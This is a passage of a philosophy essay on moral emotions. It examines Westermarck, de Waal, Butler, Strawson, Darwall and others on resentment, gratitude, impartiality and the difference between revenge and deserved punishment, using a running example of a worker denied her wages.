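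Westermarck's weakest condition, that the feeling is "not knowingly partial", is probably too broad. He mentions a dog that attacks anyone who strikes its master. The dog is angry on someone else's behalf and doesn't know it is being partial, but few people would call its anger moral disapproval. We could exclude the dog by requiring the tacit assumption of impartiality, since a dog presumably assumes nothing about how other observers would feel. But then a moral emotion already includes a thought about other people's point of view, which makes it harder to say that the feeling comes before the thinking.

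### Where anger for others comes from

Westermarck also has to explain why an injury to one person should make another person angry. Part of his explanation is that we have learned to associate blows and cries with pain, so we feel some pain when we see or hear them. But we could end this pain by leaving. Westermarck says that in the parable of the Good Samaritan, the man who passed by may have been as distressed by the sight of the wounded traveller as the Samaritan was. But the Samaritan also wanted to help, and he would still have wanted to even if he had walked away.

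Westermarck attributes this wish to affection, or what he calls the "altruistic sentiment". Affection makes us want to know what other people feel and to do something about it. Combined with sympathy, it makes us angry at whoever hurts the people we care about. Smith's spectator can get angry just by imagining herself in the victim's place, but Westermarck's has to care about the victim at least a little. This fits Ana's friend better than it fits the stranger. For the stranger, Westermarck would have to rely on the mild pleasure that he thinks people naturally take in the company of anyone they have no reason to fear or dislike.

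People can also become angry without caring about any victim. In a furious crowd, Westermarck observes, one man gets angry because the next man is angry, and often nobody asks why. Children pick up many of their ideas of right and wrong from their parents' tempers. People often dislike what is new or foreign so strongly that they come to think it wrong, though it harms nobody. This hostility is disinterested, because the people who feel it have nothing to gain, but it can also be stupid and cruel. Westermarck says that a careful judge will give little weight to moral ideas that come from mere likes and dislikes.

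Westermarck thinks that people feel anger on behalf of others much more often than gratitude. Resentment of an enemy is usually stronger than gratitude to a benefactor, even when we are the ones hurt or helped. Affection also makes us respond more readily to others' pain than to their pleasure, because it serves to protect the species. And envy can weaken gratitude on another's behalf. The stranger who was furious about Ana's wages might feel only a little warmth when she hears about the groceries, and a workmate whose own friends brought her nothing might even be annoyed. He finds no sign that the lower animals feel gratitude for kindness to another, although many of them defend one another.

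Westermarck also derives more moral terms from moral disapproval ("ought", "duty", "wrong", "right" and "justice") than from moral approval ("good", "virtue" and "merit"). Saying that the foreman ought to pay Ana means that people tend to disapprove if he doesn't. It doesn't imply that he deserves praise if he does. Paying a debt is one of Westermarck's examples of conduct that is perfectly right but doesn't tend to arouse approval. Bringing Ana groceries was good, although nobody would have blamed her friend for staying at home.

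### Custom as public disapproval

Affection favours friends and relatives, so it cannot explain why people came to expect impartiality. Westermarck explains this through custom. He believes that the first moral judgments expressed the feelings of a whole society, and that individual conscience came later. A custom is a rule as well as a habit, because people disapprove of anyone who breaks it. The rule also binds everyone in the society, and breaking it is equally wrong whoever suffers. If the builders in Ana's town have a custom that everyone gets paid on Friday, they will disapprove of the foreman for breaking it even if they don't much like Ana.

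This looks circular. Custom is a moral rule because people disapprove of those who break it, but their disapproval seems to count as moral because it is connected with custom. Westermarck anticipated this objection and replied that custom, considered as morality, is nothing but a generalisation of people's emotional tendencies, which they pass on from one generation to the next. He thought the emotion comes before the custom, and becomes disinterested and apparently impartial when a society shares it and directs it at anyone who behaves in a certain way.

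The account isn't circular if we can describe the early public anger without calling it moral, and "anger that everyone in the group feels at this kind of act" seems to do that. The historical claim that custom was once the only moral rule anyone thought of is less certain. Westermarck had no direct evidence of the earliest human societies. He relied heavily on what travellers and ethnographers wrote about peoples of his own time, and such reports can't show what the earliest societies thought.

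Westermarck uses custom to explain how moral emotions got their character, but he does not think they must always agree with custom. As societies developed, some people began to criticise common opinion based on their own feelings. Their disapproval is still moral as long as it is disinterested and apparently impartial. The stranger's disapproval of the foreman can therefore be moral even if everyone in her town thinks he was clever.

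### Tendencies to feel

Westermarck's theory allows for the stranger who condemns her tenth foreman without any anger. He says that a moral judgment does not assert that the speaker is feeling a moral emotion, and that she may feel nothing. He compares moral words with "fearful" and "admirable". We call something fearful because people tend to fear it, and it can be fearful even when nobody is afraid. Similarly, people tended to disapprove of certain acts and came to treat this tendency as a quality of the acts themselves, which they called wrongness.

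Most of the time we simply apply labels that we learned with the language. When someone takes another person's property, we call it theft and therefore wrong. The people who first used these labels felt disapproval, but later speakers can use them without thinking about their origin.

Westermarck denies that moral judgments are objectively valid, but he thinks they can be true in a limited sense. If someone who says "the foreman did wrong" means that this is so regardless of anyone's feelings, her judgment is false, as is every other moral judgment meant that way. If the judgment expresses her tendency to disapprove, it is true when she has that tendency and false when she is a hypocrite. He compares this to "the sun sets", which was false when people meant that the sun moved round the earth but can be true in the sense we give it now.

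The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this theory makes moral disagreement impossible. When the stranger says that the foreman did wrong and the brother says that he didn't, each is talking about their own feelings, and both could be correct. Westermarck replied that if one diner calls a dish disagreeable and another says it isn't, we would naturally say that they have different opinions, even though they are only expressing different feelings. But he also says that the diners would probably admit they are only expressing feelings if someone challenged them. The stranger and the brother probably wouldn't, because each thinks the other is wrong about the foreman. Westermarck could answer that the illusion of objectivity makes them think so, but then he is proposing a better meaning for moral words, since their existing meaning makes every moral judgment false.

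His theory deals better with an objection from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross pointed out that when someone first admires an act, we don't think the act has only just become good. Westermarck can agree, because the tendency to approve was there before anyone knew about the act. If Ana discovers next year that her friend went without lunch to pay for the groceries, she can say the act was already good when her friend did it.

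Westermarck's view is harder to apply to someone who has no tendency to disapprove of anything. He holds that anyone who truly means a moral judgment will recognise in herself a tendency to feel the emotion, or at least think she has one. This comes close to the necessity claim. But he also accepts that people can learn moral labels from others, so someone without the tendency could learn to call withheld wages wrong and apply the word as everyone else does. On his account of truth, her statement would be false, although the same words would be true when the stranger said them.

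### De Waal's reading

De Waal thinks the passage about what makes an emotion moral is perhaps the most insightful part of Westermarck's work. His lectures attack what he calls "Veneer Theory", the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish nature. Westermarck is a natural ally because he traces morality to emotions that people share with other animals. But de Waal also wants to explain what other primates lack. He thinks moral approval and disapproval require general judgments about how anyone ought to be treated, and that humans go radically further than other primates in making them. He considers empathy and reciprocity necessary for morality but not sufficient.

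In a 2010 newspaper essay, "Morals Without God?", de Waal was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. He wrote that sentiments are not enough, because people also want a coherent system and argue about questions like whether the death penalty fits with the sanctity of life.

So de Waal rejects the sufficiency claim, at least for sentiments such as sympathy and resentment, but he doesn't reject the necessity claim. In his lectures, he says that moral convictions can't come from cool reasoning because they require caring about others and having strong gut feelings about right and wrong.

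Westermarck would agree that Ana's personal resentment is not yet moral disapproval, because it is not disinterested. But disinterested resentment is still an emotion, and in his view general judgments come from such emotions. De Waal's wording suggests the reverse, that an emotion becomes moral when a person makes a general judgment. It also sets a higher standard, which the man who praises the killing of outsiders would not meet because he has no view about how *anyone* ought to be treated. Westermarck says that this man's emotions are moral.

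De Waal's condition has the advantage of excluding the dog that defends its master. But it uses the idea of "ought" to define a moral emotion, and Westermarck was trying to explain where that idea comes from. If people need an idea of how others ought to be treated before they can feel moral disapproval, the idea can't have come from that feeling.

Christine Korsgaard, replying to de Waal's lectures in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), argued that morality depends on a capacity to govern oneself. People can step back from a motive and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, and she doubts that other animals can do this. Ana might be angry enough to let down the foreman's tyres, but she can ask whether her anger justifies it. For Korsgaard, this ability matters more than whether the anger is disinterested.

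Philip Kitcher warned that finding sympathy in other animals does not mean we have found the core of morality. An animal with both kind and selfish impulses may act on whichever is stronger at the time. Kitcher thinks our ancestors became moral when they acquired norms that could settle such conflicts, and that they worked out these norms together by talking. Like Westermarck, he gives social rules a central place, but he thinks they are meant to control people's emotions, whereas Westermarck thought they express emotions the society already has.

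Peter Singer accepted that much of everyday morality comes from emotional responses we share with other social mammals, but he thought we reach the impartial point of view through reason. Westermarck had argued against a similar position in 1932. He denied that impartial moral judgment requires people to reason their way to rules that cover everyone. He allowed that reason had some influence, but he thought people had extended their rules to larger groups chiefly because they had come to care about more people. Singer could tell the man who praises the killing of outsiders that outsiders suffer just as his own people do. Westermarck would expect this argument to change the man's judgment only if it led him to care about the outsiders.

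## Must a moral judgment be free of self-interest?

De Waal has a point when he calls resentment and gratitude too egocentric to be moral. A man who is just as furious at losing money to a better card player as at losing it to a thief isn't judging either of them. But Ana, who resents the foreman and wants her wages, is also right that he wronged her. If having an interest in a case disqualified people from judging it, the stranger on the bus could judge the foreman, but Ana, who knows far more about what he did, could not.

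### Anger at harm and anger at injury

In *Upon Resentment and Forgiveness of injuries*, a sermon he published in 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler asks why a benevolent God gave people a passion as harsh as resentment. He distinguishes two kinds of resentment. The first, sudden anger, is an instinct, like shutting our eyes when something flies towards them. Infants and animals have it, and it helps them resist sudden force without asking who is at fault. If a workmate swings round and hits Ana with a plank, she may shout at him before she knows whether he was careless.

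Settled resentment also involves the thought that someone has done wrong. Butler says only an injury provokes it, and by an injury he means a wrong, as distinct from mere pain or loss. He says we would think a man quite mad if he coolly resented a harm that he himself didn't see as a wrong. He also observes that resentment is stronger when something makes the fault worse, and weaker when something makes it more excusable. Ana would be angrier with the foreman if they had been friends, and less angry if he had made a mistake.

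Butler then compares the victim's resentment with the bystander's indignation by changing one thing at a time. When we read an invented story about a villain, we get indignant and want someone to punish him. We would feel the same if the story turned out to be true, and would probably feel it more strongly if we knew the villain and his victim. If we were the victims ourselves, Butler says, our feeling would still be "exactly the same in kind", only stronger and longer-lasting, because our own happiness and misery are always present to us. On this account, Ana and the stranger feel the same passion against wrongdoing, but Ana feels it more strongly.

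The comparison starts with people who are already indignant about wrongs done to strangers. It suggests that they feel the same kind of anger when someone wrongs them, but not that everyone who resents his own injuries would care about the story. The foreman's brother was angry when a client withheld a payment from him, but he feels very little about Ana. Butler assumes that hardly anyone is always indifferent to wrongs done to others, which may be true, but people can be indifferent in particular cases.

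His account also raises a problem for sentimentalists. If Ana has to see the foreman's act as a wrong before she can feel settled resentment, people can't have first got the idea of a wrong from that resentment, as Westermarck thought they did. This was no problem for Butler, who thought that every man's indignation at villainy showed that he already recognised the rules of justice.

### Demanding regard for oneself and for others

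Strawson connects the victim's anger with the bystander's in another way, because he thinks both rest on a demand. We expect other people to show us a reasonable degree of goodwill, or at least not to treat us with malice or indifference, and we resent them when they treat us that way. He calls resentment and gratitude personal reactive attitudes. Indignation is a vicarious reactive attitude, which rests on the same demand made on behalf of everybody. Self-reactive attitudes, such as guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation, rest on demands that we make on ourselves for the sake of others. If the foreman lay awake on Friday night feeling bad about Ana, he would have a self-reactive attitude.

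Strawson partly agrees with de Waal, since he says that indignation deserves the name "moral" partly because it is impersonal. But he also says that anyone who can be indignant on behalf of others can be indignant on her own behalf, so Ana can be morally indignant about her own wages without having to imagine that they are someone else's.

Strawson uses an imaginary case to show how closely resentment, indignation and guilt belong together. A man resents people who injure him and feels guilty when he injures them, but he is never indignant when one of them injures another. He would have to see himself as the only person with a general claim to human regard, and as the only person on whom everyone else had such a claim. Strawson calls him a moral solipsist and doubts that he is even conceivable. As human capacities, he says, personal and vicarious attitudes "stand or lapse together".

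That is a claim about what human beings are generally capable of feeling, and Strawson allows that people differ in how much they demand for others. The brother is no solipsist, and he may well get indignant when he reads about strangers in the newspaper but not on behalf of anyone who might cost him money. So Ana's resentment of the foreman doesn't prove that she would condemn him for treating another worker the same way, but it does mean that she is able to if she is like most people.

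### What Ana claims by resenting the foreman

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall developed Strawson's idea of a demand in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He argues that a person who resents someone already assumes she has the authority to hold him to account.

Darwall explains the kind of authority he means with an example, which he repeats in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007), a summary of the book. Someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by showing him that you are in pain, so that he feels sorry for you and wants it to stop. He would then have the same kind of reason to act as anyone else who could relieve the pain, and you could give him that reason just by whimpering. Or you could demand that he get off. If he accepts your demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he refuses. Ana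 could likewise tell the foreman that she can't pay her rent, hoping that he takes pity on her. When she says "you owe me that money", she is making a demand instead of asking for pity.

You can demand that the man get off your foot as the person whose foot it is, as a member of the moral community, whose members all require this of one another, or as both. Darwall's later essay *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) calls the first "individual authority" and the second "representative authority". Ana has individual authority over the foreman, so she can insist on payment, let him off, demand an apology, or forgive him. The stranger can do none of this for her and can only blame him, as anybody may. Darwall compares this to the difference between civil law, where the injured party decides whether to sue, and criminal law, where prosecutors act for the public and don't need the victim's permission.

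He then argues that Ana can't have the first kind of authority unless everyone has the second. If the foreman wronged Ana, then, other things being equal, he did wrong. If he did wrong, he deserves blame unless he has an excuse. Anyone who blames him makes a demand on behalf of the moral community, and so assumes representative authority. Ana's resentment is personal, but if it is justified, the stranger is justified in blaming the foreman too.

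Darwall considers an opponent who would reject the first step. Friedrich Nietzsche thought the oldest obligations were debts between buyers and sellers. A creditor whose debtor didn't pay would be angry and might retaliate, but he wouldn't suppose that the debtor ought to feel guilty or that uninvolved people ought to blame him. Darwall replies that such a debt isn't what he means by a moral obligation to someone. This is reasonable, but it limits what he has proved. If Ana merely regards the foreman as a man who hasn't paid, her anger needn't commit her to anything about third parties. It does commit her if she thinks he *wronged* her, and she would then be surprised to hear the stranger say the matter was purely between her and the foreman.

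A person doesn't have authority just because she assumes she has it. The foreman may resent Ana for asking about her money in front of the others, as if workers owed him silence. According to the review of *The Second Person Standpoint* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the members of Darwall's moral community demand compliance with principles that no free and rational person could reasonably reject. That community isn't simply the people who work on the site, who might agree with the foreman. His resentment therefore rests on a mistake, while Ana's doesn't. Because either of them could be mistaken about what others owe them, resentment is more like a judgment than de Waal's description suggests.

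A morality without the victim's point of view would also be incomplete. Darwall borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's imaginary Nowheresville, whose inhabitants think it wrong to step on people's feet but have no idea that anyone has a right not to be stepped on. They might avoid your feet because you dislike the pain, but they would not see you as able to give or refuse permission. There, the stranger could say that the foreman acted badly, but Ana could not say that he had violated her rights.

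### The ground of a judgment and the position of the judge

Ana has an interest in the case, but it need not be her reason for condemning the foreman. She condemns him because she did the work, he agreed to pay for it, he has the money, and he kept it because he thinks she can't complain. These are equally good reasons for the stranger to condemn him. The requirement that a moral judgment be disinterested concerns the reasons for it, so Ana can meet it even though she is the victim.

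AdamSmithWorks finds the same distinction in Smith. On this reading, there is dignity in judging what a wrongdoer deserves by what he did and why, and not just by how it affected oneself. Smith's injured man thinks "like a judge" about a wrong done to himself.

The brother also has an interest in the case, and that interest is the ground of his judgment, because he clears the foreman to protect his money. Westermarck's substitution test would expose this by changing the judge's position to reveal the ground of his judgment. The test doesn't require the judge to have been an outsider all along.

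Ana's own interests are part of her judgment in one way. The foreman's conduct is wrong partly because it leaves her without rent money, so she can't explain the wrong without mentioning what she lost. But she can describe it as a loss to a worker who had earned her pay, and the stranger would mention the same loss. She would be judging from self-interest only if her verdict depended on the worker being herself.

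Even if position doesn't matter, courts have reason to forbid judges to hear cases involving companies whose shares they own. Other people can see a judge's shares but not his grounds, and he may be wrong about his own grounds. Butler thought that victims are especially likely to go wrong, because partiality to ourselves can make us imagine an injury or exaggerate a real one. He adds that angry people often refuse to be corrected, even when they have clearly misunderstood. Ana's continuing anger on the Tuesday after she learned about the court order would be a mild example. So a victim has reason to check her judgment with somebody like the stranger, and the stranger has reason to hear the foreman's side before agreeing with her.

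De Waal is therefore right that anger at merely losing something isn't moral disapproval, and that a verdict isn't disinterested if it rests on the judge's own gain. A judge's position is also evidence of how reliable her verdict is, since the people with the most to gain are the most likely to deceive themselves. But a resentful person can still make a moral judgment, and can make it partly because she is resentful. Ana might never have looked at the foreman's accounts if he had paid her, but her resentment can explain why she looked without being her reason for the verdict.

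### Benefit or goodwill?

Gratitude is a friendlier attitude than resentment, but it is harder to turn into a moral judgment. We first need to know what it responds to. On one view we are grateful for benefits, and on another for the goodwill behind them.

A benefit isn't enough to warrant gratitude, since Ana wouldn't be grateful to a driver who left groceries at her door by mistake. Strawson adds the case of someone who helps us only as a side effect of some other plan, and may even regret helping. If a rival builder hired Ana at a better wage purely to annoy the foreman, she would be glad of the job but would have no reason to be grateful to the builder.

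Goodwill seems better able to prompt gratitude by itself. If the friend carries the shopping across town and someone steals it from the doorstep before Ana gets home, Ana can still be grateful, though she has nothing to eat. She might be more grateful if the food had arrived. Butler noticed something similar about resentment, which is usually stronger when an injury succeeds than when someone prevents it, even if the guilt is the same. Strawson also points out that in good manners and much of what we call kindness, the benefit is mostly the other person's attitude. Ana may care more that someone thought of her on a bad Friday than about the price of the groceries.

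The way people talk about debts of gratitude gives the benefit view some support. Roberts and Telech, in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude*, speak of a triad of emotion, virtue and debt. According to Darwall, the word "obligation" originally referred to a tie that one person creates by doing something for another, so a benefactor obligated the person she helped. If gratitude only acknowledged such a debt, the size of the debt should depend on the size of the benefit, and Ana could settle it with a bag of groceries of equal value.

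We can test this with a story that de Waal tells and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spent a whole day putting in a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asked for nothing. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband without offering J. any. A few days later the neighbour suggested they take a diving course together, which cost about 150 euros. J. said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone.

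Most readers will probably find the lunch at least as bad as the diving course, although it would hardly matter next to six hundred euros of labour if gratitude were only a debt for benefits. The couple ate in front of a man who was working on their house for nothing, and didn't think of him. They failed to return his goodwill, which a plate of food would have partly done. We can judge this even though J. did no work for us, so bystanders can disapprove of ingratitude impartially, although the gratitude J. deserved would have been personal.

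### When gratitude and approval come apart

Darwall's argument about resentment doesn't work for gratitude. When Ana resents the foreman, she assumes that he had to treat her better, but her friend didn't have to bring her anything. According to the review of *The Heart & Its Attitudes* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Darwall now holds that gratitude and love have "no essential connection to responsibility". He counts them among the attitudes of the heart, through which people respond to one another without holding one another to account. The reviewer prefers to connect them to responsibility, though not to accountability. On either view, Ana doesn't demand anything by being grateful, so we can't derive a claim on behalf of everyone from her gratitude the way Darwall derives one from her resentment.

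Suppose Ana now learns that her friend paid for the groceries with money the friend stole from the locker of a workmate she has never liked. The friend's goodwill towards Ana was real, and she risked her job to help her. The groceries were as good as before. So Ana has everything that gratitude responds to, whether that is benefit, goodwill or both, but she can't approve of what her friend did.

Ana can still be grateful, because her friend saw that she was in trouble and wanted to help. The objection that goodwill at another person's expense is not really good would be convincing if Ana had known about the theft and cheerfully eaten the food anyway, but she didn't know. She should repay the workmate, and she shouldn't let gratitude persuade her that the theft was all right. She can still say, "It was kind of you, and you shouldn't have done it." Smith's spectator could likewise go along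 with the friend's wish to feed Ana but not with the theft, and he would share the workmate's resentment.

Ana can be right to be grateful to her friend even though her friend did wrong. But if she is right to resent the foreman, then he did wrong, other things being equal. When she discovers that he didn't, because of the court order, her resentment is no longer justified, even if the feeling takes a few days to go. A resentful person has to think about whether the other person had a right to do what he did, while a grateful person need only think about what the other person meant to do for her. That is why de Waal's complaint is more convincing about gratitude than about resentment.

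Gratitude can become part of a moral judgment if Ana asks whether the friend's act was good from everyone's point of view, including the workmate's. If the friend had used her own money, the answer would be yes, and the stranger could agree. Ana would then feel both gratitude and approval for the same kindness, but only the gratitude would depend on her having received it.

### One thought too many

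So far we have assumed that a moral response is better for being impartial. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied this in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). He discusses an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Fried thought it would be absurd to make the man toss a coin. But he still tried to explain why fairness permits the man to choose his wife, and suggested that the accident itself might have been random enough to satisfy fairness.

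Williams thinks it is a mistake even to look for such an explanation. The wife might hope that her husband saved her simply because she was his wife. If he also had to think that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he had "one thought too many". Ana might feel something similar if her friend handed over the groceries and said she had first checked whether morality allows people to favour their friends.

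Care ethicists have a broader objection. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), starts from the relationship between a person who cares and the person she cares for. The carer attends to this particular person's needs and puts them ahead of her own projects. Noddings doesn't think the carer should first turn her response into a principle for everyone. She accepts that, on this view, we may have no obligation to care for starving children in distant countries if we could do so only by abandoning people who already depend on us. Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), likewise rejects the idea that moral thinking always improves as it becomes more impartial. She thinks emotions, sometimes including anger, help us understand what morality requires, but she also thinks people need justice, especially in law and politics.

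Both objections are mainly about how people should act and what should move them to act. The husband in Williams's example isn't judging anyone, but someone watching from the shore could judge that he did nothing wrong, whichever of the two people was her friend. The brother of the person who drowned will wish the husband had chosen differently, but even he may admit that he would have saved his own wife too. So people can judge a partial act impartially, as the substitution test allows.

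### Can an impartial person approve of partiality?

Many philosophers answer Williams by saying that an impartial standpoint can endorse partial conduct. Everyone needs some people who will put them first, and a world in which husbands tossed a coin to decide whether to save their wives or a stranger would be worse for everybody. Peter Railton gives a careful version of this answer in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). His ideal agent tries to lead the life that does most good overall, but he doesn't think about overall good whenever he helps his wife. He helps her because he loves her, and so would rescue her without the extra thought that Williams objects to. The impartial standard stays in the background, and he would try to live differently if he found that it couldn't justify his way of life.

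In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argues against answers of this kind, which recommend partial dispositions because of the impartial good they do. A man who loves his wife sees her as important in herself. If he also sees his love as something to keep for as long as it produces good results, he has two views of it that he can't comfortably hold together. Saving the second view for moments of reflection doesn't help much, because the same man still has to hold both.

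Williams had already given another reason in the earlier essay. Deep attachments to other people always carry some risk of conflict with the impartial view. But without them, he says, a person's life wouldn't have enough substance to make him want to go on living, and then he would have no reason to care about impartial morality either. So Williams doubts that morality can reasonably require people to give up such attachments whenever they conflict with the impartial view.

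This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that love needs impartial approval before it can be a good motive, but less of a problem for the claim that moral *judgments* must be disinterested. Suppose the police ask Ana about the locker and she lies to protect her friend. She might think that the theft was wrong, that the workmate deserves her money back, and that any other witness ought to tell the truth, and still be unable to turn her friend in. Williams helps explain why she might lie, and why we might think less of her if the decision were easy, but he gives her no reason to say that the theft was all right because her friend did it.

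Noddings would object to the whole reply, because she doesn't think a caring act gets its value from anyone's impartial approval. But the theft is a difficult case for her too. The friend noticed what Ana needed and put it ahead of her own safety, so she seems to have done what a carer does. To explain why she still did wrong, we have to consider the workmate, whom she doesn't care about. Noddings could say that carers must also respond to the people they meet, and the friend meets the workmate every day. Held could say that the friend owes the workmate justice even without affection between them. On either answer, the workmate has a claim that doesn't depend on whether the friend likes her.

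## What separates revenge from deserved punishment?

The workmate can claim back the money Ana's friend took, and Ana can claim her wages. Many people would say the foreman also deserves something worse than having to pay what he already owed. People call it revenge if Ana lets down his tyres and punishment if a magistrate fines him, though in both cases someone hurts him on purpose because of what he did to Ana.

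In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that revenge and retribution, by which he meant deserved punishment, have a common structure. In both, someone inflicts a penalty for a reason and wants the other person to know the reason. Most philosophers who believe in retribution try to separate it sharply from vengeance, and *Nozick's Revenge* (1995) notes that Nozick was unusual in stressing the analogy. He still found five differences between revenge and retribution. Most writers on the subject have accepted his list, according to Bonorino's *¿Existe una diferencia conceptual entre venganza y castigo?* (2017).

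| Nozick's contrast | Revenge on the foreman | Retribution |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution answers a wrong; revenge may answer any harm or slight | Ana lets down his tyres because he laughed at her boots | The magistrate fines him because he had no right to keep the pay |
| The seriousness of the wrong limits retribution; revenge has no such internal limit | Ana stops after two tyres because a guard is coming | The magistrate sets a fine to suit one week's withheld wages |
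| Revenge requires a personal tie to the victim; retribution doesn't | Ana's cousin does it "for what you did to my cousin" | The magistrate has never met Ana |
| Revenge involves pleasure in the other person's suffering; retribution needn't involve any feeling | Ana waits by the fence to see his face | The magistrate has no wish to watch him pay, though she may be glad that justice was done |
| Retribution commits a person to treating like cases alike; revenge doesn't | Ana does nothing about the next foreman who keeps a worker's pay | The magistrate has to fine the next foreman too |

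### Avengers who keep to a limit

Leo Zaibert argued in "Punishment and Revenge" (2006) that none of these contrasts works. He thinks people say "revenge" when they want to condemn a punishment as barbaric, and that the word marks no other difference. As Bonorino explains, Zaibert compares individual acts from the point of view of the person who performs them. He also compares revenge with punishment in general, deserved or not. If we define punishment as deserved, he says, we assume what a justification of punishment is supposed to prove. Whitley Kaufman went further in 2013 and called retributive punishment just another name for revenge.

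Of the proposed differences between revenge and punishment, pleasure is the easiest to give up. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, imagines a mother who kills her child's murderer because she can't bear his continuing to exist. She doesn't care what he feels and takes no pleasure in killing him, but this is surely revenge. Kaufman adds that custom often obliged people to avenge distant relatives, for whom they may have felt very little. He also thinks we misread the proverb that revenge is a dish best served cold. It seems to have meant that avengers should wait until they were calm enough to be fair, not that they should savour the result. Officials aren't always indifferent either. Zaibert thinks that anyone who punishes what she sees as a wrong feels at least a little emotion about it, and he doubts that we can tell pleasure in suffering from pleasure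 in justice. Ana, watching by the fence, might not know which of the two she felt.

The idea of revenge seems to include some limit, though a very generous one. Zaibert imagines a western in which villains burn a man's ranch and kill his cattle, and the man responds by destroying the entire state with a nuclear device. Hardly anyone would call that a revenge story. Real avengers have often kept to much stricter limits. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* quotes William Ian Miller's complaint that philosophers picture revenge as a crazy, unbalanced reaction, which "no real revenge culture would put up with". Rosebury mentions the Laurel and Hardy film *Tit for Tat*, in which two shopkeepers take turns damaging each other's goods.

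Nozick could reply that these limits come from something other than the wish for revenge. Westermarck gives him some support. He says resentment grows with the injury but doesn't balance one pain exactly against another, so an angry person may want a head for a tooth. He thinks the rule of an eye for an eye came from the rest of the group, who sympathised with both the injured person and the offender and so wouldn't let either suffer more than the other. This resembles Smith's idea that resentment has to come down to a level the spectator can share. But Westermarck's account helps Nozick less than it seems to, because a magistrate's sense of proportion probably has the same social origin. Kaufman asks why an eye for an eye should count as an external limit on revenge while proportion counts as an internal limit on punishment.

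Avengers can also act on principle. Zaibert's examples are mafiosi and vigilantes, who may punish everyone equally for the same offence. Nozick himself admits that nothing prevents an avenger from adopting a general rule. Zaibert says that denying this "smacks of mere stipulation".

Zaibert's objections to the personal tie are less convincing. If "personal" means intimate, he says, we can't tell how close the avenger has to be to the victim. If it means unregulated, then locking a rapist in a state prison is punishment but locking him in an identical cell in someone's house is revenge, and he doesn't think the building should make that difference. He adds that on Nozick's view nobody could punish himself. But Nozick says only that a punisher doesn't *need* a tie to the victim, so she may have one. Kaufman's objection is better. Nozick lets avengers act through agents, and lets the tie be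 as loose as belonging to the same group, so a state that punishes on behalf of its citizens would also have a personal tie.

The remaining contrast is that retribution is for a wrong, while revenge need not be. Zaibert objects that wrongness is a feature of an act and harm is a feature of its results, so a slight wrong can do great harm and a serious wrong can do very little. Most people who take revenge also believe that someone has wronged them, as Butler's account of settled resentment would lead us to expect. At best, then, this contrast separates punishment from revenge for a mere harm or slight.

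### What remains of the contrasts

Zaibert is right that one act can be both revenge and deserved punishment. Ana might decide that a flat tyre is about what any foreman deserves for keeping a worker's pay, and then let down one tyre and go home. But we can also read Nozick's list as a list of what a person has to answer for when she claims to be giving someone what he deserves.

Suppose the magistrate learns that a court had ordered the foreman to keep the money. She has to cancel the fine, because by her own standard there is nothing to punish. If Ana learns the same thing and lets down the tyres anyway, she treats him unfairly, but she still gets her revenge. Burning the van would also be revenge, though far more than he deserved. If the magistrate fines this foreman and lets off another who did the same, she owes everyone an explanation, whereas Ana wouldn't owe one for taking revenge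 on only one of them.

Three of the contrasts therefore hold as standards for deserved punishment, which must respond to a wrong, stay within a proportionate limit and treat like cases alike. An avenger could meet these standards even where a bad magistrate would not. Pleasure doesn't distinguish revenge from deserved punishment, but the personal tie does in a weaker form. If the foreman deserves a fine, anybody has a reason to want him fined, while Ana's cousin might act only because the victim was *his* cousin.

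Bonorino agrees that the distinction is weak for acts and feelings, but thinks it holds for institutions. That seems right as a description, since courts and vendettas obviously differ, but it is harder to say why the difference should matter to someone who believes that wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer. Rosebury imagines that Dave punches him hard in the face for no good reason, and that he punches Dave back equally hard. Dave can't complain, because he would have to appeal to a rule he has just broken. Most people still think the second punch is wrong, usually because victims go too far or private retaliation leads to feuds. These are good reasons to leave punishment to magistrates, but they concern consequences. A pure retributivist thinks desert justifies punishment whatever the consequences, so he can't use these reasons to explain why Dave's victim shouldn't hit back.

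### Mackie's paradox

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Retributivism*, asks why wrongdoing should call for suffering. In "Morality and the Retributive Emotions" (1982), he describes a paradox in which we can't make sense of a retributive principle within a reasonable system of moral thought, but can't get rid of it either.

Mackie separates three principles that people often run together. Under negative retributivism, we must not punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than in proportion to what they did. Under permissive retributivism, we *may* punish the guilty. Both make sense to him, because a person who violates other people's rights can't fairly claim the same rights for himself. Under positive retributivism, we *ought* to punish the guilty, because a wrong act is in itself a reason for a penalty. But if punishing the foreman will make nobody better off, why is the fact that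 he kept Ana's pay a reason to hurt him?

One common answer is that the wrongdoer owes a debt to society. But hurting a debtor doesn't repay the debt. If Jones owes Smith ten dollars, throwing the money away would hurt Jones as much as paying Smith would, and Smith would still be owed the money. Hegel thought punishment annuls the crime. Mackie finds this incomprehensible, since no penalty can undo something that has already happened. He suspects it sounds plausible only because punishment may prevent *other* crimes.

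Others compare punishment to a penalty kick, which takes away an advantage a player gained by breaking the rules. This at least makes sense, but it would set bizarre penalties. A businessman who sped to a meeting and won a $100,000 contract there would owe a fine of $100,000, while someone who murdered a man for one dollar would owe one dollar.

Punishment might also satisfy victims or denounce the crime. Mackie replies that these are intended benefits of punishment, so they can't show that a wrong act in itself calls for a penalty. They may also depend on people already believing that wrongdoers deserve punishment. And if the victim's satisfaction decided the sentence, the foreman would be punished less for robbing a forgiving worker than for robbing a vindictive one.

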